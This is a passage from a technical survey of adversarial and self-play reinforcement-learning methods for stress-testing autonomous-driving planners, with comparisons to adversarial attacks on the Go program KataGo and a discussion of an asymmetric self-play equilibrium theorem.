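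The reward in adaptive stress testing favours likely failures. Lee and colleagues argue that a tester can almost always reach some failure: an oncoming car can swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, and no planner could avoid it. Engineers learn more from the failures that are most probable under a model of how the surroundings normally behave. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) puts the goal in one line:

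maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

Here s₀ to s_t are the successive scenes, a₀ to a_t are the disturbances the adversary chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as all scenes with a collision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. A car controlled by a modified Intelligent Driver Model approached a crosswalk, and the adversary controlled the pedestrians. For each pedestrian, the adversary chose an acceleration in two directions and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed, so it could search for crashes that combined unusual pedestrian movement with sensor errors. The simulator only had to provide functions to reset the scene, advance it by one step and report whether it had ended.

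The adversary received 0 points for a collision, the best possible score. If a run ended without one, it lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It also lost log(1 + M) points at each earlier step, where M measures how far its choices were from typical behaviour. For example, a run that ends with the pedestrian three metres from the car scores −13,000 or worse, while a run in which the car hits the pedestrian after 50 steps, with M = 1 at each, scores about −35. Any collision therefore scores higher than any miss, and a collision scores higher when the adversary's behaviour is more typical.

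The method found a collision in all three test scenes, but only one pointed to a fault in the planner, which ignored a pedestrian approaching the kerb until the pedestrian had stepped into the road. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame. What counts as typical behaviour also depends on the pedestrian model, and Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average.

Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with the older solver, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and explores the promising branches. In the first scene, learning took 800,000 simulator steps, while a single tree search took about 4.9 million on average. They report 491 million for tree search because they multiply that average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the scene where the pedestrian's normal walk already led to a collision, a single search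 took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the 800,000 that learning needed. Learning is therefore more worthwhile when the crash is hard to find. The learned policy also found more probable crashes in all three scenes. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* then changed the learner so that one policy could handle many variants of a scene.

### Deciding which attacker earns the reward

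With several adversaries on the road, a crash does not show which of them caused it. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained one or two adversaries against a rule-based driver in the AirSim simulator. The driver followed a recorded path along a two-lane, one-way road and backed away from any car that came too close. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late.

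Each adversary's reward has two parts, r = personal + α × adversarial, where α sets the balance between them. The personal part rewards keeping to the road and arriving quickly, so an adversary that rams the driver loses it. The adversarial part totals 1 when the driver fails, and Wachi divides it in two stages.

To find which adversaries contributed to a failure, the method reruns the failed scene with one adversary at a time. Any adversary that makes the driver fail alone is a class 1 contributor. The method then reruns the scene with pairs of the remaining adversaries, and so on up to a chosen group size. Three adversaries tested singly and in pairs need at most six reruns, but ten tested in groups of up to three can need 175, so the method suits small numbers of adversaries. The reruns are a variant of an older idea, counterfactual credit, which rewards an agent according to how the outcome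 would have changed without it.

The method then spreads the reward over time in proportion to exp(−β × distance), so the adversary receives the most reward for the steps when it was closest to the driver. With β = 2 and distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 units at three successive steps, the shares are 10, 28 and 62 per cent. Other contributors receive rewards scaled to their own closeness, reduced for those that needed help.

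Wachi also keeps successful and failed runs in separate replay buffers and samples from each in a fixed proportion, so that training batches still include the rare failures. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs in which the driver failed.

| Version of the adversary | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, no adversarial reward | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Personal and adversarial reward only | 5.4 | 6.9 |
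| With separate replay buffers | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| With reward spread over time | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| With reward spread over time and culprits identified | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| All three devices | 78.1 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial reward only, no personal reward | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The adversaries in the last row also failed in 98 per cent of runs, because they rammed the driver. Those with all three devices failed in about 3 per cent, roughly as often as ordinary traffic. Spreading the reward over time accounts for most of the improvement, which fits the earlier point that adversaries learn slowly from a single reward at the end of a long rollout. Identifying the responsible adversary helped by 23 points even when there was only one, so some of the gaps between versions may reflect variation between training runs. The driver was also very simple, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how a modern planner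 would fare.

### A small training budget in CARLA

Sharif and Marijan attacked policies that drive from camera images. In a CARLA town, two cars approached a T-junction, each with a policy trained by PPO for 610 episodes (300,672 steps). Like the cars, the adversary saw 84-by-84-pixel camera images, and it chose among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. It trained against one of the cars for 101 episodes (57,728 steps), less than a fifth of the training each car had received.

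The experiments compared two rewards for the adversary. Both rewarded progress and speed, and both added 0.05 per step for leaving the lane or the road. The collision reward also added 5 for a crash, while the off-road reward had no term for other cars. Yet the off-road adversary led to more collisions. Averaged over 50 test runs, the two cars' rates of collision with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, were zero without an adversary, 0.19 and 0.10 with the collision adversary, and 0.55 and 0.40 with the off-road adversary.

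The short training probably explains part of this. The collision adversary's reward fluctuated throughout training, while the off-road adversary's settled about halfway. In 101 episodes, a bonus available at nearly every step is much easier to learn from than a rare reward for a crash. An adversary with no incentive to attack also caused crashes by driving strangely in view of cameras. The baseline runs had no third car, and no control run put an ordinary car in the adversary's place, so the results don't show whether the crashes came from hostile driving or from two lightly trained policies reacting to an unfamiliar sight.

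### When crashes are too rare to learn from

Training against a frozen planner often stalls, as the CARLA study shows, because few early rollouts against a good planner end in a crash. Designers therefore usually shape the reward. In *ARC* (2021), the adversary drives ahead of the car under test and earns more reward as the gap behind it shrinks. Its actions are limited so that the following car could always have avoided the collision.

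*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) uses learning only to surround the target, not to cause the crash. A group of cars trains in an open space without roads, with rewards for approaching, encircling and then enclosing a target. This takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In the full simulator, the trained group steers the surrounding traffic into position around the ego vehicle. When one car gets close enough, hand-written rules take over and carry out a manoeuvre, such as cutting in and braking, based on US government studies of what happens before real crashes.

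The method detected violations at a rate up to 136.2 per cent higher than the best earlier technique. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry, includes it among its recommendations. The learned part is trained without the planner, so it needs no retraining for a new one. However, the final attack can only be one of a set of hand-written manoeuvres, while a fully learned adversary might find others.

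### The same crash again and again

An adversary that does learn tends to repeat the same attack, a problem known as mode collapse. Suppose cutting in causes a crash 20 per cent of the time and sudden braking 10 per cent. Training will push the adversary to cut in every time, although the braking crashes may expose a separate fault in the planner.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used adaptive stress testing, with tree search as the solver, to find 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25, the front car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved up to the car, so no change to the planner could have prevented the failure.

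They then added a bonus for novelty. The method reduces each failure to a fixed number of points along its path, and the bonus for a new failure grows with the average distance between its points and those of failures already found. With the same amount of search, the 25 failures now included 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 were still pedestrians walking up to cars. Distance between paths is a crude measure of novelty, because two paths can be far apart and still end in the same kind of crash.

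*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate adversary for each type of accident. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, and the researchers train an adversary with each. People watch the results and pick the best and worst so that the model can improve the reward functions. The model then writes rewards for crashes during left lane changes, crashes during right lane changes and rear-end collisions. A learned filter penalises rollouts that end in the wrong type of accident or in one that was not the planner's fault.

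This is one of the stronger recent attacks on fixed driving policies. On a simulated highway and roundabout, against three different policies, it found more types of failure than an earlier method designed for variety, and it succeeded more often than adversaries trained with expert-written rewards. Each adversary trained for 10 million steps, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. Covering three accident types for one policy in one setting therefore took 90 million steps, not counting the reward functions they rejected. The method searches only for the accident types on its list, which limits the variety of failures it can find.

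### Faults that belong to one planner

An adversary trained against a frozen planner can specialise in that planner's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) ran the same search for collisions against two end-to-end planners. Most of the attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive were more varied. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two driving policies each failed in 51.43 per cent of cases under attack, but their collisions followed different patterns, so planners with equal failure rates can have different faults. Neither attack used reinforcement learning, but the crashes that a learned adversary finds also depend on the planner it trains against.

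This specialisation is useful if the tester cares about one particular planner, but it is a problem if the tester wants general conclusions or trained the adversary against a stand-in. The usual remedy is to test the adversary on several planners. Ruan and colleagues trained their attacker for 3,000 episodes on each route against a single stand-in driving policy, then replayed its most dangerous runs against three policies and averaged the results. One of the three was trained with the same algorithm as the stand-in, so the average may overstate how well the attack transfers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests its attacker on a wider range of planners, including recorded cars that cannot react, the Intelligent Driver Model and a PPO policy. The attacker's lead over rival methods was largest against the two that react.

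Nie and colleagues tested their learned adversary as the traffic for seven planners. Every planner's score fell, but the average drop was small, from 70.24 to 67.46. A small, consistent drop would be expected from an adversary that exploits weaknesses the planners share, since exploiting faults specific to one planner would require training against that planner.

### When the planner changes

An update to the planner changes μ, so the adversary no longer faces the environment it was trained in. If the old adversary then succeeds less often, the update may have removed the fault or, as with fixed attack paths, the planner may only be driving differently. The tester has to train the adversary again to find out which. Starting from the old adversary's weights usually takes less training than starting from scratch.

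Lee and colleagues devised a more direct check for updates, called differential adaptive stress testing. It runs two versions of a system side by side and rewards the adversary for finding scenes where only the new one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X was due to replace. Because the search skips faults that both versions share, it can test whether an update made anything worse but can't establish that the new version is safe.

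### What happened in Go

The best-documented attack on a frozen opponent comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, which is close to the query access a tester has to a black-box planner.

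The adversary began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first played early, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more positions before each move, advancing when its win rate passed a threshold. The network also learned from lost games by predicting other outcomes, such as which player would own each point on the board. Both methods address the rare-reward problem, and both could be used for driving if the developer has kept older versions of the planner.

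The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It had trained for 20.4 days on one graphics card, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's own training. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

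A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Its training took about 2,223 GPU-days, 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. Against the original program searching 10 million positions per move, it won 72 per cent of 50 games.

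Both adversaries lose to amateur Go players, so a strong player can have a weakness that much weaker players do not share. Likewise, an adversary that beats a good driving planner might not beat a worse one. The ring attack policy also transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People could exploit the weakness much more widely than the policy that found it could, so a tester should study an adversary's crashes as well as count them.

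KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, about half the original amount, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network searching 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and broke all of them:

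- More practice from ring positions: an adversary with a larger ring won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence: the final program beat the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42 per cent of games at the same search level. A newly trained adversary won 81 per cent when the program searched 512 positions, after using less than 5 per cent of the program's training compute. At 4,096 positions it won only 4 per cent.
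- A new network design, the vision transformer: the resulting program lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted ring attack.

The defences made attacks harder, and training against any one fixed adversary was effective and took little computing. In the alternating rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

In Go, the rules decide who lost and an adversary can only play legal moves, so every win exposes a mistake. A driving adversary, however, can cause a crash that no planner could have avoided. The Go results therefore support the claim that a frozen opponent's weaknesses can be found and are hard to remove, but they don't help a tester decide which crashes reveal a weakness in the planner. They also cast doubt on self-play as a source of robustness. With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process, because a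 program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

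## Why does ordinary self-play produce cooperative traffic, and how can it be made hostile?

Copies of a driving policy that practise together learn to keep out of each other's way, because both cars can reach their destinations and a crash stops both. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so two copies of a program that practise together are always attacking each other. Cooperative traffic suits a developer who wants a good driver, but a tester who wants to find a planner's mistakes has to make the other cars hostile.

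### One network drives every car

In symmetric self-play, a single policy controls every road user in the scene. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale example, the GIGAFLOW simulator, built at Apple. One network controls its cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians, up to 150 at once on a map. The network runs separately for each agent, and two cars in the same scene act differently because they have different positions and destinations. Each agent observes the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their destinations. PPO updates the network using the pooled experience of all the agents.

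In simplified form, the reward for agent i is

R_i = goal_i − w_c · crash_i − w_o · off-road_i − w_r · red-light_i,

plus smaller terms for comfort, progress and lane keeping. Each weight w sets how much the agent loses for that event. Every term concerns the agent's own drive, so an agent gains nothing when another car crashes. An adversary trained against a frozen planner earns its reward for exactly that.

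### Why copies learn to yield

Suppose two cars with this reward reach a merge point together, and each can go or yield. A car that goes while the other yields earns 1. A car that yields arrives late and earns 0.9. If both go, they crash and each earns −3.

Let q be the probability that the other car goes. Going then earns (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−3) = 1 − 4q on average, and yielding earns 0.9, so going is better only if q is below 0.025. Because the same network drives both cars, training raises q when it is below 0.025 and lowers it when it is above. Once q settles there, both cars go, and crash, in 0.025² of encounters, or about one in 1,600.

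Real cars seldom reach a merge at the same moment, and the network observes which one is ahead. If it learns that the car ahead goes first and the other yields, crashes disappear, and neither car gains by breaking the rule. Nobody has to program the rule, because it follows from a reward that penalizes a crash far more than a short wait.

This traffic soon becomes uneventful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that ordinary driving increasingly dominated the training data, and they discarded about 80 per cent of the steps because the network could learn almost nothing from them. When they set every agent to drive safely, the agents averaged 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

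### Learning to merge

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) studied these effects on a much smaller scale, in a zipper merge, where two streams of traffic must cross each other within a short stretch of road. Each car had to reach one of three randomly chosen exits. Cars earned 100 points for success, and lost 500 for a collision and 250 for leaving the road.

Tang first tested scripted drivers that followed the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes only into a safe gap. They reached their exits in 62.8 per cent of runs and collided in 0.8 per cent, so most of their failures were not collisions. A policy trained among these drivers succeeded in 94.8 per cent of runs. But when copies of that policy made up half the traffic, its success rate fell to 77.2 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.0 to 12.4 per cent. Tang warns that a learner can exploit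 the drivers it trains with. If they always brake for a merging car, the learner will force its way in, which is dangerous among drivers who do not give way.

Tang then trained the policy in two more stages, each time adding earlier versions of it to the traffic. In the last stage, 10 per cent of cars were scripted, 50 per cent ran earlier policies and 40 per cent ran the policy being trained. In that mixture, the final policy succeeded in 98.2 per cent of runs and collided in 1.4 per cent. It had learned to yield, overtake, use its turn signals and move over within its lane to avoid an encroaching car.

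The headline improvement from 63 to 98 per cent compares different drivers in different traffic. In purely scripted traffic, the final policy succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs and the first policy in 94.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Self-play therefore taught the policy to cooperate with other learned drivers, but there is little sign that it improved driving among scripted ones.

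Self-play can teach a policy to give way without teaching it to obey stop signs. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained GIGAFLOW-style policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no penalty for ignoring stop signs, and reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the policy had nobody to give way to, and in another 24 per cent it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous.

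The same policies sometimes got stuck among CARLA's scripted cars. When one pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars braked in time, but neither then made way. Yielding avoids the crash, but clearing the road afterward requires the other driver to have compatible habits.

### Drivers with different priorities

One way to make the traffic more hostile is to vary the agents' rewards. At the start of each GIGAFLOW run, the simulator draws a separate set of reward weights for every agent and gives them to the network as extra inputs. This technique, called reward conditioning, trains the network to drive well under each set of weights. A tester can then choose the weights to get the matching driving style without further training.

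The collision weight ranges from 0 to 3 and the red-light weight from 0 to 1, while the weight for following the lane direction varies by a factor of 100. As a result, some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each agent observes only its own weights, so it can tell a reckless driver from a careful one only by how they drive.

The merge example shows why hidden weights lead to more crashes. Suppose the simulator draws each driver's crash penalty C uniformly between 0 and 3, and only that driver knows it. A driver gains by going if others go with a probability below 0.1/(1 + C), so drivers with the lowest penalties go and the rest yield. At the threshold penalty c, the share of drivers who go, c/3, equals 0.1/(1 + c), which gives c ≈ 0.24. About 8 per cent of drivers therefore always go, and two of them meet and crash in about one encounter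 in 154, ten times as often as when every driver had the same penalty.

Even the most reckless of these drivers is not trying to crash. Its collision penalty is 0, but it still loses its goal in a crash, so it goes only if it expects the other car to yield more than 90 per cent of the time. It crashes when a planner doesn't yield as its practice partners did. Details of the simulator can make a crash more or less harmful to the agent. In the version by Sisask and colleagues, a collision ends an agent's drive only if its collision weight is at least 0.5, so a driver with a lower weight can hit a car and carry on.

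Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added drivers that make mistakes. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at arbitrary moments. The network could not predict when these faults would occur, so the agent could not compensate for them. The researchers left these agents' experience out of the training data.

Two findings limit how much a tester can expect from changing the reward weights alone. In the first, GIGAFLOW tested 200 random sets of weights on nuPlan scenes and measured which settings best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The driver's preferred position in its lane explained the most, followed by how closely it had to pass its waypoints. Neither the collision weight nor the red-light weight was among the top six. Ordinary scenes offer few chances to be reckless, so those two weights may matter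 more in crowded scenes.

Bad driving can also come from a flaw in the reward rather than from the chosen weights. Sisask and colleagues confirmed that reward conditioning produced varied driving styles. But when they set every weight to its maximum, which should give the most law-abiding driver, the policy still ran red lights. In 16 per cent of the 110 violations they inspected, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the simulator penalised only crossing the line. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93, so GIGAFLOW's drivers may not share this fault.

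### Mixed traffic and conflicting goals

Another way to add pressure is to include drivers and obstacles that the network does not control. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy practising only against itself can settle into "perfectly symmetric equilibria". For example, if every copy moves right to avoid a head-on collision, the habit fails when an oncoming driver moves left.

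Their simulator breaks this symmetry with scripted cars. Some follow the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may switch modes partway through a run. Others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. The simulator also adds parked cars, clusters of crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. The learned agents have random reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW, and a tester can adjust these weights after training.

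These additions were meant to produce a better driver, and the resulting traffic is gentle. In a test that continued recorded Waymo scenes, 0.6 per cent of the vehicles controlled by TerraZero collided, the lowest rate among the methods that Wu and colleagues compared. Obstacles can still make driving difficult for a planner, since a lane closure forces a merge however cooperatively the other cars drive.

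*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an article by the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, describes creating more conflict in traffic by changing the drivers' goals. The company trains trucks and cars together on highways and reports that they learn to yield and to wait for clearer gaps without being programmed to. Its engineers then give many vehicles overlapping goals, for example by telling 60 per cent of them to change lane at once. Each driver still avoids crashing, but there are now more conflicts than yielding and waiting can easily resolve. The article gives no crash rates or other results, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) controls highway traffic in a similar way, through each vehicle's goal, speed, range of actions and type.

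### Anchoring drivers to human behaviour

Self-play drivers can also drift away from human habits, for instance by accelerating unnaturally to reach a goal sooner. A planner that crashes among such drivers may have met a situation that never occurs on a real road. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, address this by anchoring the policy to a traffic model trained on recorded human driving. The model assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements a car could make next, and training penalises the policy for straying from those probabilities:

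objective = ordinary PPO objective − β · KL(policy ‖ human model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. Suppose the human model gives a 70 per cent chance of continuing, 25 per cent of braking and 5 per cent of cutting in. A policy with probabilities of 67, 23 and 10 per cent for the same actions has a divergence of 0.02, while one with 45, 5 and 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.87. The number β sets the strength of the anchor. The researchers also tried rewarding each action by its probability under the human model, but this helped little and made the driving less varied.

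SPACeR measured realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how well 32 simulated continuations of a scene cover what the recorded drivers did. Plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and CAT-K, a strong model trained directly on human driving, 0.766. SPACeR's policy has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million for CAT-K, and simulated 211.8 scenes per second on one graphics card, compared with 22.5 for CAT-K. Human data may not be necessary for this level of realism, since TerraZero reached 0.740 using only recorded maps. The score is also flawed because it favours simulated cars that collide where sensor noise made the recorded cars appear to collide.

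In *SPACeR*, a blog post for the simulation company Applied Intuition, Chang and Rangesh (2026) write that changing the anchor's strength can produce aggressive cut-ins and inattentive pedestrians for stress tests. The post gives no data for this, and the paper varies the anchor only to measure realism.

There is also a reason to doubt it. For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward minus β · KL chooses each action with a probability proportional to

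(probability under the human model) × exp(reward/β).

If a cut-in earns 0.2 more than the alternatives, the policy cuts in 6 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 28 per cent at β = 0.1. If it earns 0.2 less, because it risks a crash, the same reduction in β lowers cut-ins from 4 per cent to under 1 per cent. Weakening the anchor therefore makes the policy do more of whatever the reward favours, and the usual self-play reward favours safe driving. This is consistent with the collision rates that Wu and colleagues quote, which are 3.8 per cent for plain self-play, which has no anchor, and 3.6 per cent for SPACeR. To get hostile traffic, a designer would probably have to change the reward as well as the anchor.

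Chang and colleagues scored 38 planners in SPACeR traffic, in CAT-K traffic and among replayed recordings, then checked how closely the scores agreed. SPACeR's scores agreed less with the replay scores than CAT-K's did, which the researchers interpret as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically. A worse simulation could produce the same result, so the comparison does not settle which traffic is the better test.

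### Turning the traffic on a black-box planner

A tester can use a population with adjustable driving styles to attack a planner without further training. The tester puts the planner in one car, lets the self-play network drive the rest, and searches over their style settings with an algorithm such as the cross-entropy method, using only the crash results.

The main difficulty is the number of settings. GIGAFLOW's policy takes 12 reward settings, so ten cars with separate settings give the search 120 numbers to choose, and black-box search works poorly in large spaces. A tester could give all the cars the same settings or vary the settings of only the two cars nearest the planner.

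One setting can also look worse than another by chance, because of a few crashes more or less. Telling a 5 per cent crash rate from a 10 per cent one takes roughly 200 rollouts per setting. Trying 50 settings would then take 10,000 rollouts, or 800,000 planner decisions if each rollout lasts eight seconds and the planner decides ten times a second.

No published study appears to have run this search, so its success against a black-box planner is untested. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), which tested planners among several kinds of traffic with fixed settings. The researchers trained one reward-conditioned network by self-play and picked aggressive, normal and cautious driving styles from it. They also trained a plain self-play policy with a simpler reward. The table gives the scores, out of 100, on 1,000 Waymo scenes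 chosen for their many interactions.

| Planner under test | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Plain self-play traffic | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 15.1 | 20.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 28.1 | 33.8 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Plain self-play policy | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
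| PDM-Closed with self-play policy as backup | 57.1 | 74.0 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |

All five planners did better in plain self-play traffic than among scripted drivers, including the three that had never practised with it, as one would expect if ordinary self-play produces accommodating drivers. Every planner did worse in all three styles of reward-conditioned traffic than in plain self-play traffic, although the difference in rewards may explain part of the gap.

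Cautious traffic was the hardest of the three styles for every planner, and aggressive traffic was the easiest. This is probably because of the score, which is zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Cautious drivers may hold the planner up until it runs out of time, while aggressive ones may clear the road, since the simulator removes cars that reach their goals. A search that minimised this score might therefore select slow traffic that blocks the planner without endangering it. A tester looking for crashes would need to count them separately.

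Even an explicit attack reward can have this effect. When Nie and colleagues used their trained adversary as traffic, the planners' scores fell most for progress and time to collision, and barely changed for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit.

Counting only crashes would bring back the problem of reckless adversaries, because the search would favour drivers who do not care about colliding.

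## How does asymmetric self-play find crashes that could have been avoided?

Asymmetric self-play rewards crashes that another driver could have avoided. A teacher network creates dangerous scenes for a student network, and it loses credit if it cannot drive through the same scenes safely. An adversary that is rewarded for every crash learns to leave the planner no way out. Researchers first used asymmetric self-play to set goals for a single learner, with the teacher looking for states the student could not yet reach. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi applied it to traffic in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024).

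### Driving the same scene twice

Training starts from a recorded scene, which supplies a map and the starting positions and speeds of the cars. The program picks some cars at random as attackers and simulates the scene twice from the same start. In the mixed run, the teacher drives the attackers and the student drives the other cars. In the solo run, the teacher drives every car. The teacher's objective is

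teacher = C_mixed − C_solo + β · (L_mixed + L_solo).

C_mixed is the expected number of student-driven cars that crash in the mixed run, and C_solo is the expected number of cars of any kind that crash in the solo run. L_mixed and L_solo measure how closely each run resembles human driving, as the logarithm of its probability, and β sets how much that resemblance counts. The student's objective is

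student = −C_mixed + β · L_mixed.

Suppose one attacker faces one victim. If the attacker swerves across at the last moment, the student crashes in 60 per cent of runs when it drives the victim's car, and the teacher crashes in 55 per cent when it drives that car. If the attacker cuts in with more warning, the student crashes in 10 per cent of runs and the teacher in none. An adversary that earns 1 for each crash would choose the swerve. The teacher would choose the cut-in, which scores 0.10, while the swerve scores 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.50. The teacher's own crash rate is doubled because both cars count against it when it crashes.

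Without the realism terms, the objective compares how well two drivers handle the same scene. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a wider family of methods in which a teacher builds scenes that maximise the gap between the student and the best possible driver, known as regret. Such a teacher tends to build the simplest scenes that the student cannot yet solve. The best possible driver isn't available, so Zhang and colleagues compare the student with the teacher instead. Similarly, Nie and colleagues score their planner by how much worse it does than a reference policy under the same attack. With either substitute, a scene looks unsolvable if only a driver better than the substitute could survive it.

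The realism terms are defined by the probability that a human would drive a given way, but Zhang and colleagues have no formula for that probability, so they approximate it with the distance between the simulated and recorded paths. A sensible lane change therefore counts as unrealistic if the recorded driver stayed in lane. Their printed formula also has a minus sign that would reward unlikely driving, but they explain the term as a log-likelihood, which is the only reading that fits its purpose.

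### Two loopholes in the solo run

The teacher can score well in the solo run without showing that the scene has a solution, because it drives every car and can coordinate them. An attacker could swerve at the victim in both runs and pull away at the last moment only when the victim drives the way the teacher does. The scene would then count as solvable even though the student could not have avoided the crash.

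The three-player variant splits the teacher into an adversary, which drives the attackers in both runs, and a demonstrator, which drives their targets in the solo run. Only the adversary receives the markers that identify attackers and targets. The demonstrator has the same inputs and architecture as the student, so the student can in principle learn whatever the demonstrator does, including any way of cooperating with the attackers.

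In action replay, the program records the attackers' steering and acceleration in one run and repeats them exactly in the other, choosing at random which run comes first. When the mixed run comes first, the demonstrator must escape the same movements that made the student crash.

A replayed attacker does not react. If the demonstrator brakes earlier than the student did, a live attacker might brake as well, but the replayed one repeats its recorded movements. The solo run therefore shows only that one fixed sequence of movements was survivable, not that the victim could have escaped an attacker that kept responding.

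### The equilibrium theorem

Zhang and colleagues also prove what the student can do if training reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither network can raise its score while the other stays the same. Let L* be the realism of the mixed run at that point. Take any rival teacher that can drive the whole scene without a crash, and let L_attack be the realism of its run against the student and L_solve the realism of its own crash-free run. If

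L_attack > L* + 1/(2β),

then the student crashes only if

L_solve < L_attack − 1/β.

In other words, the student fails a sufficiently realistic scene only when the ways out are much less human-like than the crash.

The proof has two steps, and each relies on one network copying another:

1. The teacher's score at equilibrium cannot exceed 2βL*. If it did, rearranging the objective would give −C_solo + βL_solo > −C_mixed + βL*. The teacher would then be driving the student's cars better than the student does, by the student's own measure, and the student could gain by copying it.
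2. Suppose a rival teacher breaks the theorem. Its solo run has no crashes, the student crashes against it, and L_solve is at least L_attack − 1/β. Its score is then more than 2βL_attack − 1, which is more than 2βL*. The teacher could gain by copying the rival, so this was not an equilibrium.

For the same L*, a smaller weight β permits the student fewer crashes, but the guarantee covers fewer scenes. At β = 0.5, the guarantee covers attacks at least 2.7 times as probable as the mixed run, and the student may crash only if the crash is more than 7.4 times as probable as the solution. At β = 0.25, these thresholds rise to 7.4 and 55. At any β, the guarantee leaves out attacks that are only as realistic as the teacher's own.

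Several assumptions are doubtful in practice. Nothing guarantees that gradient training reaches an equilibrium, and in the experiments the student was still improving on dangerous scenes while the teacher's return stayed flat. The student must also be able to copy the teacher, which requires a large enough network and the same information. The three-player variant meets the information requirement, but action replay weakens the copying argument, because a demonstrator that avoids a crash against an attacker's recorded actions has not shown what would happen if the student copied it against a live attacker. Zhang and colleagues also state the theorem as an if-and-only-if but prove only the direction given above, which is the useful one.

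The first step of the proof also has a consequence for testers. Rearranged, it becomes

C_mixed − C_solo ≤ β · (L_mixed − L_solo).

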